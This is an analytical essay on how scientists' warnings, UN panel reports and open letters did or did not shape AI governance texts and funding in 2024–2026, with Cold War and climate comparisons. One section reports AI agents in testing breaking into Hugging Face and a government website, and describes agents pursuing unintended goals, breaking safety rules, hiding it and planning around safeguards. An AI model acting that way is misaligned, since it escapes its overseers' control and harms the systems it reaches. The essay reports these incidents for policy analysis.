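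The consensus did not last. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

Unlike the signatories of an open letter, the panel has a right to be heard. It must present its findings at every dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), and it can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate lasts three years, whereas the dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session.

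Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the panel's members wrote their preliminary report in three months. Their central warning, on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also wrote that governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. In the United Nations' press release (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

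*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights some of the figures. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The panel again made no policy recommendations, and its co-chairs explained that making them would politicise its work.

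### Geneva: one close match

Delegations from more than 160 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel presented its report on the first day. The dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary records what the co-chairs heard, including the panel's presentation, and governments did not negotiate it. A reference to the panel's report in the summary therefore does not mean that governments accepted the report's findings.

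The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks; the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. The list does not include the panel's central warning about safeguards.

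The most likely case of uptake is in the first area. The co-chairs wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". The panel had found that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it. The report came out more than two months before the summary, so it could have influenced the wording, and the match passes the hoop test.

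It is still weak evidence, because governments had been asking for capacity for months. In the consultations before the dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs would probably have written such a line without the panel.

The summary may also overstate how much governments agreed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of the statements delegations submitted, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the G77 and China. Japan's and Türkiye's statements didn't mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law. Access to AI technology was the only theme that recurred throughout.

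Tanner and colleagues quote unnamed participants in a later discussion of the summit who thought the panel had taken the UN's debate beyond capacity-building and into safety and security. But safety was already one of the dialogue's four themes in the consultations that began in January, six months before the panel reported. The panel therefore did not put safety on the agenda, though it may have given delegates better arguments about it.

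### Uptake outside the summits

The evidence that commissioned reports have influence is better outside the summit texts. The first full report divided AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to participants in the same discussion, these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and affect how officials there track risks. They also said that California's law on reporting AI incidents draws on the international report. The three categories are more distinctive than a general call for safety, so their reappearance is fairly good evidence that the report was used, although the claim that they reappeared rests on unnamed participants.

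None of this would show up in a comparison of summit declarations. Officials drafting a law need definitions and categories. A commissioned report supplies them in a form that officials in rival countries can cite without appearing to follow each other, which an open letter of a few paragraphs can't do. The October 2023 paper and its *Science* version contained detailed proposals, but a government that adopted them would have taken sides on regulation.

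Regular reports also let scientists raise a finding again the next year, with new evidence, if one summit ignores it, as UNEP does with the emissions gap. Repeating an open letter takes a new campaign, and the press may be less interested the second time.

### Hosts and rival powers

The same kind of report preceded the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits, but the outcome texts changed. Ministers described severe risks in Seoul, while the Paris and New Delhi texts were mainly about access and economic benefits. The reports cannot explain this change, because the evidence of risk was growing over the same period. The hosts' priorities fit the change better. The Korea Economic Institute notes that Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity" before the Seoul summit. France emphasised investment and the public interest, and India emphasised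 development.

American policy changed too. In 2024 the United States signed all three Seoul texts. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it refused to sign in Paris, and at New Delhi the American delegation said it rejected global governance of AI. The same governments nominated advisers for the second report as for the first, except the United States. In Geneva an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth.

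China, meanwhile, is building its own institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western countries and few African ones took part. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals.

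The United States and China both endorsed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, so their rivalry alone doesn't decide whether a summit produces a text. But either government can refuse a specific commitment, and a host that wants both to sign has a reason to leave such commitments out. A scientific report does little to change this, since neither government disputes that the other's AI could be dangerous.

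In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) object that researchers and affected communities had documented most of the harms long before the Geneva meeting, so another review of the evidence won't produce action. They also complain that the panel and the dialogue seldom named the companies and governments responsible. The UN cannot enforce anything said there, and Aneja and Gupta would like it to set expectations for companies, including mandatory disclosure.

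Their objection is strong for harms governments already know about, such as deepfakes. It is weaker for frontier risks, because governments may not know what the newest models can do, and delegations from poorer countries often have no experts of their own to ask. Rietig found that such delegations were the most open to outside advice in the climate talks. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), a note of a meeting on the UN process, records concern that models trained in rich countries perform poorly elsewhere, and the panel could tell these delegations something new about that.

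The next dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test of the panel's influence because governments will have to negotiate. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The panel published a first short brief in September 2026, and its next annual report will inform the meeting. If the finding that safeguards are falling behind AI's capabilities reaches delegations before they start drafting, and governments accept it in their own text, the panel will have a much stronger claim to influence than it had in Geneva.

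## Can the effect of a warning be separated from that of an accident?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Over the following months, AI company employees, the UN's scientific panel and hundreds of researchers warned governments about such AI systems. In November, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris.

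It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed, because an accident can prompt scientists to write a letter and also alarm ministers directly. The letter will then look influential even if no minister read it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 leaders discuss AI standards with company heads in Évian, France |
| Summer | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face |
| 29 July | Press reports the petition by AI company employees |
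| 21 September | The UN panel publishes a brief on the breach; 22 leaders publish the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" |
| 22 September | President Trump rejects international governance of AI at the UN |
| 23 September | Company heads brief the UN Security Council |
| 30 September | Press reports a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 13 October | About 400 scientists publish an open letter |
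| 9 November | Paris declaration |
| 30 November | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" |

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, after the breach, according to Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026). The petition came out before the other texts and could have influenced them all, but the leaders' call doesn't include its distinctive demand, an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.

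The nearest thing to uptake was a speech on 22 September in which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). By then the heads of AI companies were also publicly asking for slower development (International Business Times, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026), so Guterres could have taken the idea from them.

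### The UN brief and the leaders' call

The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in the breach. The agents had a misaligned goal (one their developers did not intend), they were capable of pursuing it, and their environment let them.

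The panel gave two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it. In that case a better-secured test environment might not be enough, because a capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

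Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their call on the same day. The signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

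The brief fails the hoop test for this text because it was published the day the text was released, too late to shape wording the signatories had to approve beforehand.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), describes how Støre recruited one signatory. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Carney agreed so quickly that he had probably made up his mind already.

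The call doesn't mention the panel, and there is no public evidence that the drafters had seen the brief or consulted panel members. They could still have learned of the panel's findings privately. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, is Canadian, and Canada joined the call early.

The leaders did cite other experts. Their call first mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems, then warnings from "leading scientists and executives". The announcement from Stubb's office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives as background warnings from researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies, along with Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity. It does not mention the breach.

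This is some evidence that the warnings mattered, though leaders also cite experts to justify what they already want to do. Some of the warnings came from company heads rather than from joint statements by scientists. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster, mentions that the heads of several large AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had recently called for slower development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Company heads have inside knowledge that academics lack, but they also had to explain the recent incidents, so their warnings were partly a reaction to the same accidents that had alarmed governments.

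### Demands that governments already knew

Most of the leaders' requests predated the brief, and some probably predated the breach. At the G7 summit in June, Macron urged rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Altman called for an "international forum" to write rules, according to Newsday (2026). Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who said governments and companies had discussed a US-led forum for safety standards. Officials must have planned that meeting before the summer, so the breach is unlikely to have prompted it.

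In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported on 17 July that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role. In their October 2023 paper, Bengio and other scientists had asked for incident reporting and access to models before release.

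The leaders differed from the companies' plans on who should run the new institution. They wanted UN members to explore it together, without giving the United States a special role. Their idea of convening states when capabilities cross a threshold is also less common than testing or incident reporting, so a historian tracing the source of the call could start there.

The leaders' call left out the demands that would have constrained companies most. The 2023 paper included demands for legal liability and for powers to license or pause development. After the UN meetings, Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' concern but asked for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, including AI that improves itself. The call contains none of these. Company heads had already accepted most of the adopted demands in some form. Governments may have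 listened to executives more than to scientists, or milder demands may have been easier for 20 countries to sign.

Two days after the call, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council, which France had pressed to take up AI and security. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, described the sequence of events at the Council as unprecedented. Because the agents had broken into Hugging Face, diplomats who heard Delangue ask for better disclosure were hearing a warning from the victim of the accident. We therefore can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the accident.

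### The scientists' letter and the Paris declaration

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. They wanted developers to keep advanced models isolated from external networks at first, under independent oversight. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards (rules for keeping a model inside its test environment) and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually be open to the public.

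The Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models two days before the letter appeared, too early to be a response to it. Meanwhile, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems.

Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. This declaration is separate from the one that about 60 countries endorsed in Paris in February 2025.

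The table compares it with the leaders' call and the scientists' letter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised mechanisms that would let them shut down a system.

| Subject | Leaders' call, 21 September | Scientists' letter, 13 October | Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and oversight | Mandatory testing before release; independent evaluation | Independent oversight of advanced models | Standards that national authorities set or recognise; oversight by those authorities; independent evaluation |
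| Containment | None | Strict standards, with models isolated from external networks at first | Shutdown mechanisms |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | A registry, eventually public | Incident reporting as an urgent priority |
| International institution | Explore one that can set standards and enable verification | A body to oversee containment and incident reporting | A "structured framework for cooperation" |
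| Test results | More transparency | No specific demand reported | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; build a public repository |

The letter passes the hoop test, since it came out almost four weeks before the declaration. But its most distinctive demand was to isolate models from external networks, which is meant to prevent them from reaching outside systems. A shutdown mechanism is a different kind of safeguard, because it helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Independent evaluation and incident reporting match the letter better, but the leaders' call already contained both.

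The public repository resembles the scientists' registry but would hold different information. The signatories planned to include material such as testing protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results. The scientists wanted a record of security incidents, which would show how safeguards had failed in practice. A company could publish every non-sensitive test result without disclosing a breach.

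The clearest addition to the call is publishing evaluations in a standard format, which probably came more from governments' earlier work than from the letter. The signatories wanted evaluation methods and results to be "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", and the leaders had asked in September that countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. The declaration names existing networks that could help, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

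The signatories also said they were building on the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the leaders' call. They credited researchers in general terms but did not name the scientists' letter or the UN panel's brief. This omission is a reason to doubt that either document was a main source, but not a conclusive one, since governments may prefer to cite their own meetings.

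The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian copy omits verification. The text Government.nl published the next day is titled "Paris Declaration" instead of "Paris Call". Verification matters because countries that distrust each other need some way to check compliance, as the nuclear test talks showed. However, the leaders' call had already mentioned it, so its appearance is not evidence that the scientists had an effect.

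Bengio signed the letter, and he signed the declaration on behalf of LawZero, his AI safety organisation. If one of the scientists' ideas appeared in the Paris text, Bengio might have proposed it directly to French officials, and the letter might have played no part. His signature on the declaration shows that he had access to the process and accepted the result, but not that he changed the wording.

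Five of the six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the leaders' call in September. The sixth, France, was the host and had been calling for joint regulation since at least June. The letter therefore cannot have turned any signatory from an opponent of international rules into a supporter. Fifteen other countries that had joined the call did not sign the declaration in Paris on the day, but they may not have been asked, and it remains open for signature.

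CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the declaration too weak. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Governments had promised in Seoul in 2024 to work on such limits, but they still had none after a breach, a UN brief and a letter from 400 scientists.

### The same accident, different governments

The United States had the most direct reason to respond, because the breach involved an American company and the July petition was addressed to the American government. On 22 September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. About a week later, AI executives signed an agreement that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding".

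Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined this White House accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters. The scientists' October demand for binding oversight was partly a response to the accord. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris declaration.

The accord shows that the administration felt some need to respond, but not what it was responding to. Euronews mentions pressure from the public and lawmakers, and repeated reports of AI systems escaping their confines. Only the week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing. So the public was learning of new accidents while scientists were still writing about the first.

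American officials didn't withdraw from the subject entirely. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, though the United States did not sign. China signed neither the leaders' call nor the Paris declaration. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the call when it came out.

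Governments everywhere could read the same warnings and the same news of the breach, so neither can explain why some signed and others refused. The governments' differing interests explain more. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, told the public broadcaster that it was fair to ask what an appeal would change, but that his government had little choice. A few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research, he said, so Norway had to use every diplomatic tool it had. A country that can regulate those companies directly has less need of an international agreement, and the American government may also fear losing its lead. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he heard the American president say the only thing that mattered was beating China.

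The breach and the warnings may still have mattered. Norway, Finland and Canada had the same interests a year earlier, before they launched any joint call, so those interests can explain which governments acted but not why they acted in September 2026.

### Why the credit can't simply be divided

Ideally, a researcher would compare cases with both an accident and warnings, only an accident, only warnings, and neither. The 2023 warnings about AI come closest to a case with only warnings, since they did not follow a breach like this one. They may have helped Britain's prime minister justify the Bletchley summit, so governments can respond without an accident. A case with only an accident would be harder to find, because experts are bound to comment on one this serious.

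Even with such a comparison, it might be impossible to say how much the breach and the warnings each contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had a 5% chance of agreeing on a text like the Paris declaration with neither a breach nor warnings, a 10% chance with only one of them, and a 60% chance with both. Removing either one would lower the chance by 50 percentage points, but the two together raised it by only 55. We can't add the two effects or give each a share of the credit, because in this example each has most of its effect only when the other is present.

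It seems more plausible that the breach and the warnings both contributed to the 2026 outcome than that either did so alone. The breach made an old concern urgent, and experts supplied explanations and remedies that governments could use. The ozone talks also combined an alarming discovery with expert advice, but historians can trace scientists' numbers into the ozone treaty, whereas the 2026 texts contain no such number.

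The Paris text offers one clue to what experts added, because the breach could be interpreted in more than one way. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Governments that agreed with him could have limited themselves to better security during testing. The Paris signatories instead listed risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" alongside the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons.

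The leaders' call does not mention misalignment. The word entered this series of texts after the UN panel had published a brief on the subject, so the brief passes the hoop test. But misalignment was already a common term among AI researchers, and governments at Bletchley had mentioned control problems "relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration's wording therefore makes the brief's influence only slightly more likely. It is better evidence that experts of some kind had influenced governments over several years, because nobody could get the idea of misalignment from news of a break-in alone.

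The governments' own papers would help more than the published texts. Norwegian and Finnish officials know when they began drafting the call. If they started in July, soon after the breach became public, the executives' warnings in September cannot have prompted it. If they started only in mid-September, the delay would suggest that the breach alone had not been enough. Similarly, a Paris draft from before 13 October would show which passages predated the scientists' letter.

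Britain may provide another text to compare. During the week of the UN meetings in September, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Britain still planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

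Burnham's ambition came before the October letter, so the letter did not cause it. The compact and the leaders' call cover similar subjects, so finding those subjects in a G20 text would be weak evidence of the scientists' influence. Rules on isolating models from external networks would be better evidence, because the scientists asked for them and the leaders had not. But the G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments that stayed out of the earlier agreements, and Britain would have to persuade them.

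## Have statements brought money?

On 24 October 2026, eleven days after about 400 scientists published their letter on AI, Britain's Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier AI models. The letter probably didn't produce the money, because the Treasury takes months to prepare a Budget and the scientists' reported demands concerned rules rather than funding. But Budgets have dates and amounts, so we can ask who recommended a payment, when, and whether the government had asked for their advice.

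### From a failed estimate to Vela Uniform

American tests in October 1958 contradicted the seismic estimates that the Conference of Experts had agreed on that August. The chairman of the President's Science Advisory Committee then appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner and asked it how to detect more explosions without adding staffed control posts. Its members included Hans Bethe, Carl Romney and John Tukey, who argued the American case against Soviet scientists later that year.

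The panel met on 6 and 7 January 1959. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), its members thought that installing about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10 would strengthen the signal by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 relative to background noise. They also suggested adding about 35 unmanned stations for each post. Equipment would cost $10,000 to $30,000 per station, or $350,000 to about $1 million per post, before installation. American officials therefore had the idea of automatic stations more than three years before scientists proposed them at the 1962 Pugwash conference, although Soviet officials may still have learned of it there.

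The members added that seismic research had received less support than many other sciences. In March they asked for a seismology programme run as "a single package, centrally directed and funded", and for experimental explosions, some of them probably nuclear. The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) summarised the request for Eisenhower's science adviser.

The Defense Department began a research programme on 2 September 1959 in response to the panel's report, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran the programme, and the part on underground explosions became known as Vela Uniform.

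The table combines figures from the National Research Council, the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*, and Bates's *Vela Uniform* (1961). None are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | About $500,000 | All federal support for seismology |
| Fiscal year 1960 | $10 million | Vela Uniform |
| Fiscal year 1961 | $66 million a year | Vela Uniform |
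| 1961 | Almost $30 million | All federal spending on seismological research |
| 1959 to 1969 | $202 million in total | Seismology for test detection |
| 1970 | $31 million | ARPA's seismic research |
| 1979 | $8 million | ARPA's seismic research |

Federal spending on seismology rose about 60-fold in four years. Barth puts the increase in the early 1960s at more than 30-fold and describes how it turned a small academic discipline into a major enterprise for universities, industry and the military. Vela Uniform's $66 million exceeds the total for seismological research, probably because it also paid for prototype detection stations and underground explosions.

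The White House announced the increase to $66 million in May 1960, just after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Many people took the announcement as a reply, according to Time's *The Atom*. The U-2 affair cannot have caused the programme, which was already eight months old. A more ordinary reason for the timing was that American, British and Soviet scientists were due to compare their research programmes on 11 May.

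Others in Washington had their own reasons to support the spending. The military wanted to detect Soviet tests with or without a treaty, and opponents of a test ban had little reason to resist research that might require new nuclear explosions. But the government also adopted the panel's design, a central programme with its own budget, so the scientists probably influenced both how much it spent and how.

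A later request from one of the same scientists suggests how much the arms talks mattered. Frank Press, a seismologist on Berkner's panel, chaired a White House committee that in 1965 proposed a ten-year programme of earthquake research. Congress did not set up a national earthquake programme until 1977, when it authorised $55 million, after further studies and a destructive earthquake in California in 1971. Both requests came from scientists advising the White House, but the government acted within six months on the one that served its arms negotiations and took twelve years to act on earthquake research.

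### The ozone fund

When governments agreed in London in June 1990 to stop using CFCs, they also created the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into it to cover poorer countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments set the budget for 1991 to 1993 at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty.

That condition is the best evidence of why governments paid. China and India had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and would not join without money and technology. They had more than a third of the world's people, used few CFCs and expected to need many more refrigerators. Their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

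Some of the extra $80 million may have been needed because two countries of that size had more factories to convert, not just to persuade them to sign. But the treaty's expert panels cannot have prompted the decision to fund poorer countries. In Helsinki in May 1989, before the panels reported, governments had already promised to develop a funding mechanism.

Scientists had nevertheless given China and India some of their bargaining power. The Würzburg modellers had shown in 1987 how much future ozone loss depended on developing countries. Without such predictions, richer governments would have had less reason to care whether the two countries joined.

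Every three years since then, the treaty's panel of technical experts has estimated what poorer countries will need, and governments have negotiated the fund's next refill from that estimate. They agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

### Climate finance

In the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009, rich countries promised nearly $30 billion in total for 2010 to 2012 and set a joint goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. The British prime minister, Gordon Brown, had proposed about $100 billion a year that June. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, backed the figure the day before the conference was due to end, on condition that the large developing countries opened their emissions cuts to scrutiny.

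The scientists' Bali declaration of 2007 named no sum of money. Economists had made estimates, but a World Bank study that put the cost of adapting to climate change at $75 billion to $100 billion a year appeared in September 2009, too late to be the source of Gordon Brown's $100 billion proposal. Developing countries had asked for 0.5% to 1% of rich countries' national income, at least twice as much as they were offered. Negotiators seem to have settled on $100 billion because it was a round number. By the OECD's count, rich countries first reached it in 2022, two years after the deadline.

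At Baku in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. Experts were closer to the bargaining this time. The presidencies of earlier climate conferences had commissioned a group of economists, the Independent High-Level Expert Group on Climate Finance, to estimate how much those countries needed. When a draft on 22 November proposed $250 billion, the group called it too low and asked for $300 billion by 2030 and $390 billion by 2035. Brazil proposed the same figures. Two days later, governments settled on $300 billion by 2035.

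The economists' figure passes the hoop test, and a government is known to have proposed it. But $300 billion is the obvious round number above $250 billion, so negotiators could have reached it without the economists. Governments also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources by 2035. This matches the group's estimate of how much outside finance developing countries need, but African governments had been asking for that amount since 2021.

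The Baku decision also quotes an official estimate that developing countries' climate plans would cost $455 billion to $584 billion a year up to 2030. Governments included this estimate but promised only $300 billion a year, which is between half and two-thirds of that amount and is not due until 2035.

### Britain's £100 million

Britain's money for AI came before the extinction statement. Ministers announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" on 24 April 2023, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The Center for AI Safety published the statement 36 days later. The government had first announced the taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy, which RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March, before the pause letter.

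Safety wasn't the main purpose of the money either. Officials planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models (large general-purpose systems such as those behind chatbots) and on buying these models for public services. They presented safety partly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public, so that more people would use the technology.

After the extinction statement, the UK government emphasized safety more but did not change the amount of funding. In the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published that June, Sunak linked the taskforce to "our leadership in AI safety and development". The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit ended. The government's *Prime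 Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes Sunak's promise to invest in safe AI for the rest of the decade, but gives no annual amount.

The warnings may therefore have redirected money that ministers had already secured. The warnings were not the only influence. Ritchie and colleagues trace the institute to concerns that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Those concerns affected both ministers and the scientists who wrote to them.

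The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. That October, Britain's science and technology department budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9% cut before inflation. The budget came nine months after the first full International AI Safety Report.

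The £120 million increase came a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for spending it. Spending it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to that year's security incidents, which involved OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing and had increased pressure on governments to act. As with the Paris declaration, we can't tell how much the experts' warnings added to the effect of the incidents.

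Most of the new money went elsewhere. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package at about £600 million. Four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The money included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for defending computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models.

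### The demand for a third

Britain's published figures allow a rough test of the October 2023 paper's demand that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, though the result depends on what counts as safety. The 2025 Spending Review allotted £2 billion to the government's plan for promoting AI, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has separately committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years from 2026, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

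| Counted as safety | Total AI spending used | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's original £240 million | £2 billion plan, which includes the institute | 12% |
| Institute's original £240 million | Institute plus UKRI, £1.84 billion | 13% |
| £360 million, with the 2026 increase | Institute plus UKRI, £1.96 billion | 18% |
| £655 million, adding biosecurity and cyber defence | All of these plus UKRI, £2.255 billion | 29% |

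The last row uses a generous definition of safety research, because using AI to spot pathogens or software flaws may protect people but doesn't make AI itself safer. The calculation also leaves out other new public spending on AI and assumes that the government spends all the 2026 money by 2030. The lower figures may be slightly too low, because some of UKRI's £1.6 billion will go to safety projects. Even so, for safety to make up a third of the total alongside £1.6 billion of other AI research, Britain would need to spend £800 million on it, more than twice what the institute is due to receive.

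Company spending is harder to check, because accounts don't usually list safety research separately and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The best-known numerical promise, which OpenAI made in July 2023, came before the October paper. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the responsible team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the share of its total would probably have fallen as the company grew.

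### Advice that governments asked for

In these four cases, money most often followed advice that governments had requested. No open declaration named a sum that governments then paid. Commissioned panels have an advantage because they report to officials who have a decision to make, and because they can describe a programme in enough detail for a ministry to fund it.

But governments also tend to ask for advice when they are already willing to spend, so commissioned reports would come before new money even if they had no effect. The earthquake committee of 1965 shows that a request from the White House was not enough by itself to bring funding. Vela Uniform is the programme most likely to have resulted from scientific advice, because the recommendation, the programme's design and the later official account all agree. Even there, the evidence suggests only that scientists shaped and probably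 enlarged spending that the government had its own reasons to want.

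## Does it matter who signs?

Most members of Lloyd Berkner's 1959 seismology panel were little known outside government and physics, but the panel probably influenced public spending more than any petition from Nobel laureates. Organisers of open declarations still work hard on their lists of signatories. The table compares eight of the statements discussed so far.

| Statement | People and countries | Eminence | Industry | Ties to governments | Best evidence of influence |
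|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 11 from 6 countries | 9 Nobel laureates | None | None in office | Led to the Pugwash conferences; nothing specific in the Geneva text |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Experts from 8 countries | Specialists | No company delegations | Governments appointed them | Detection plan in Eisenhower's offer of talks |
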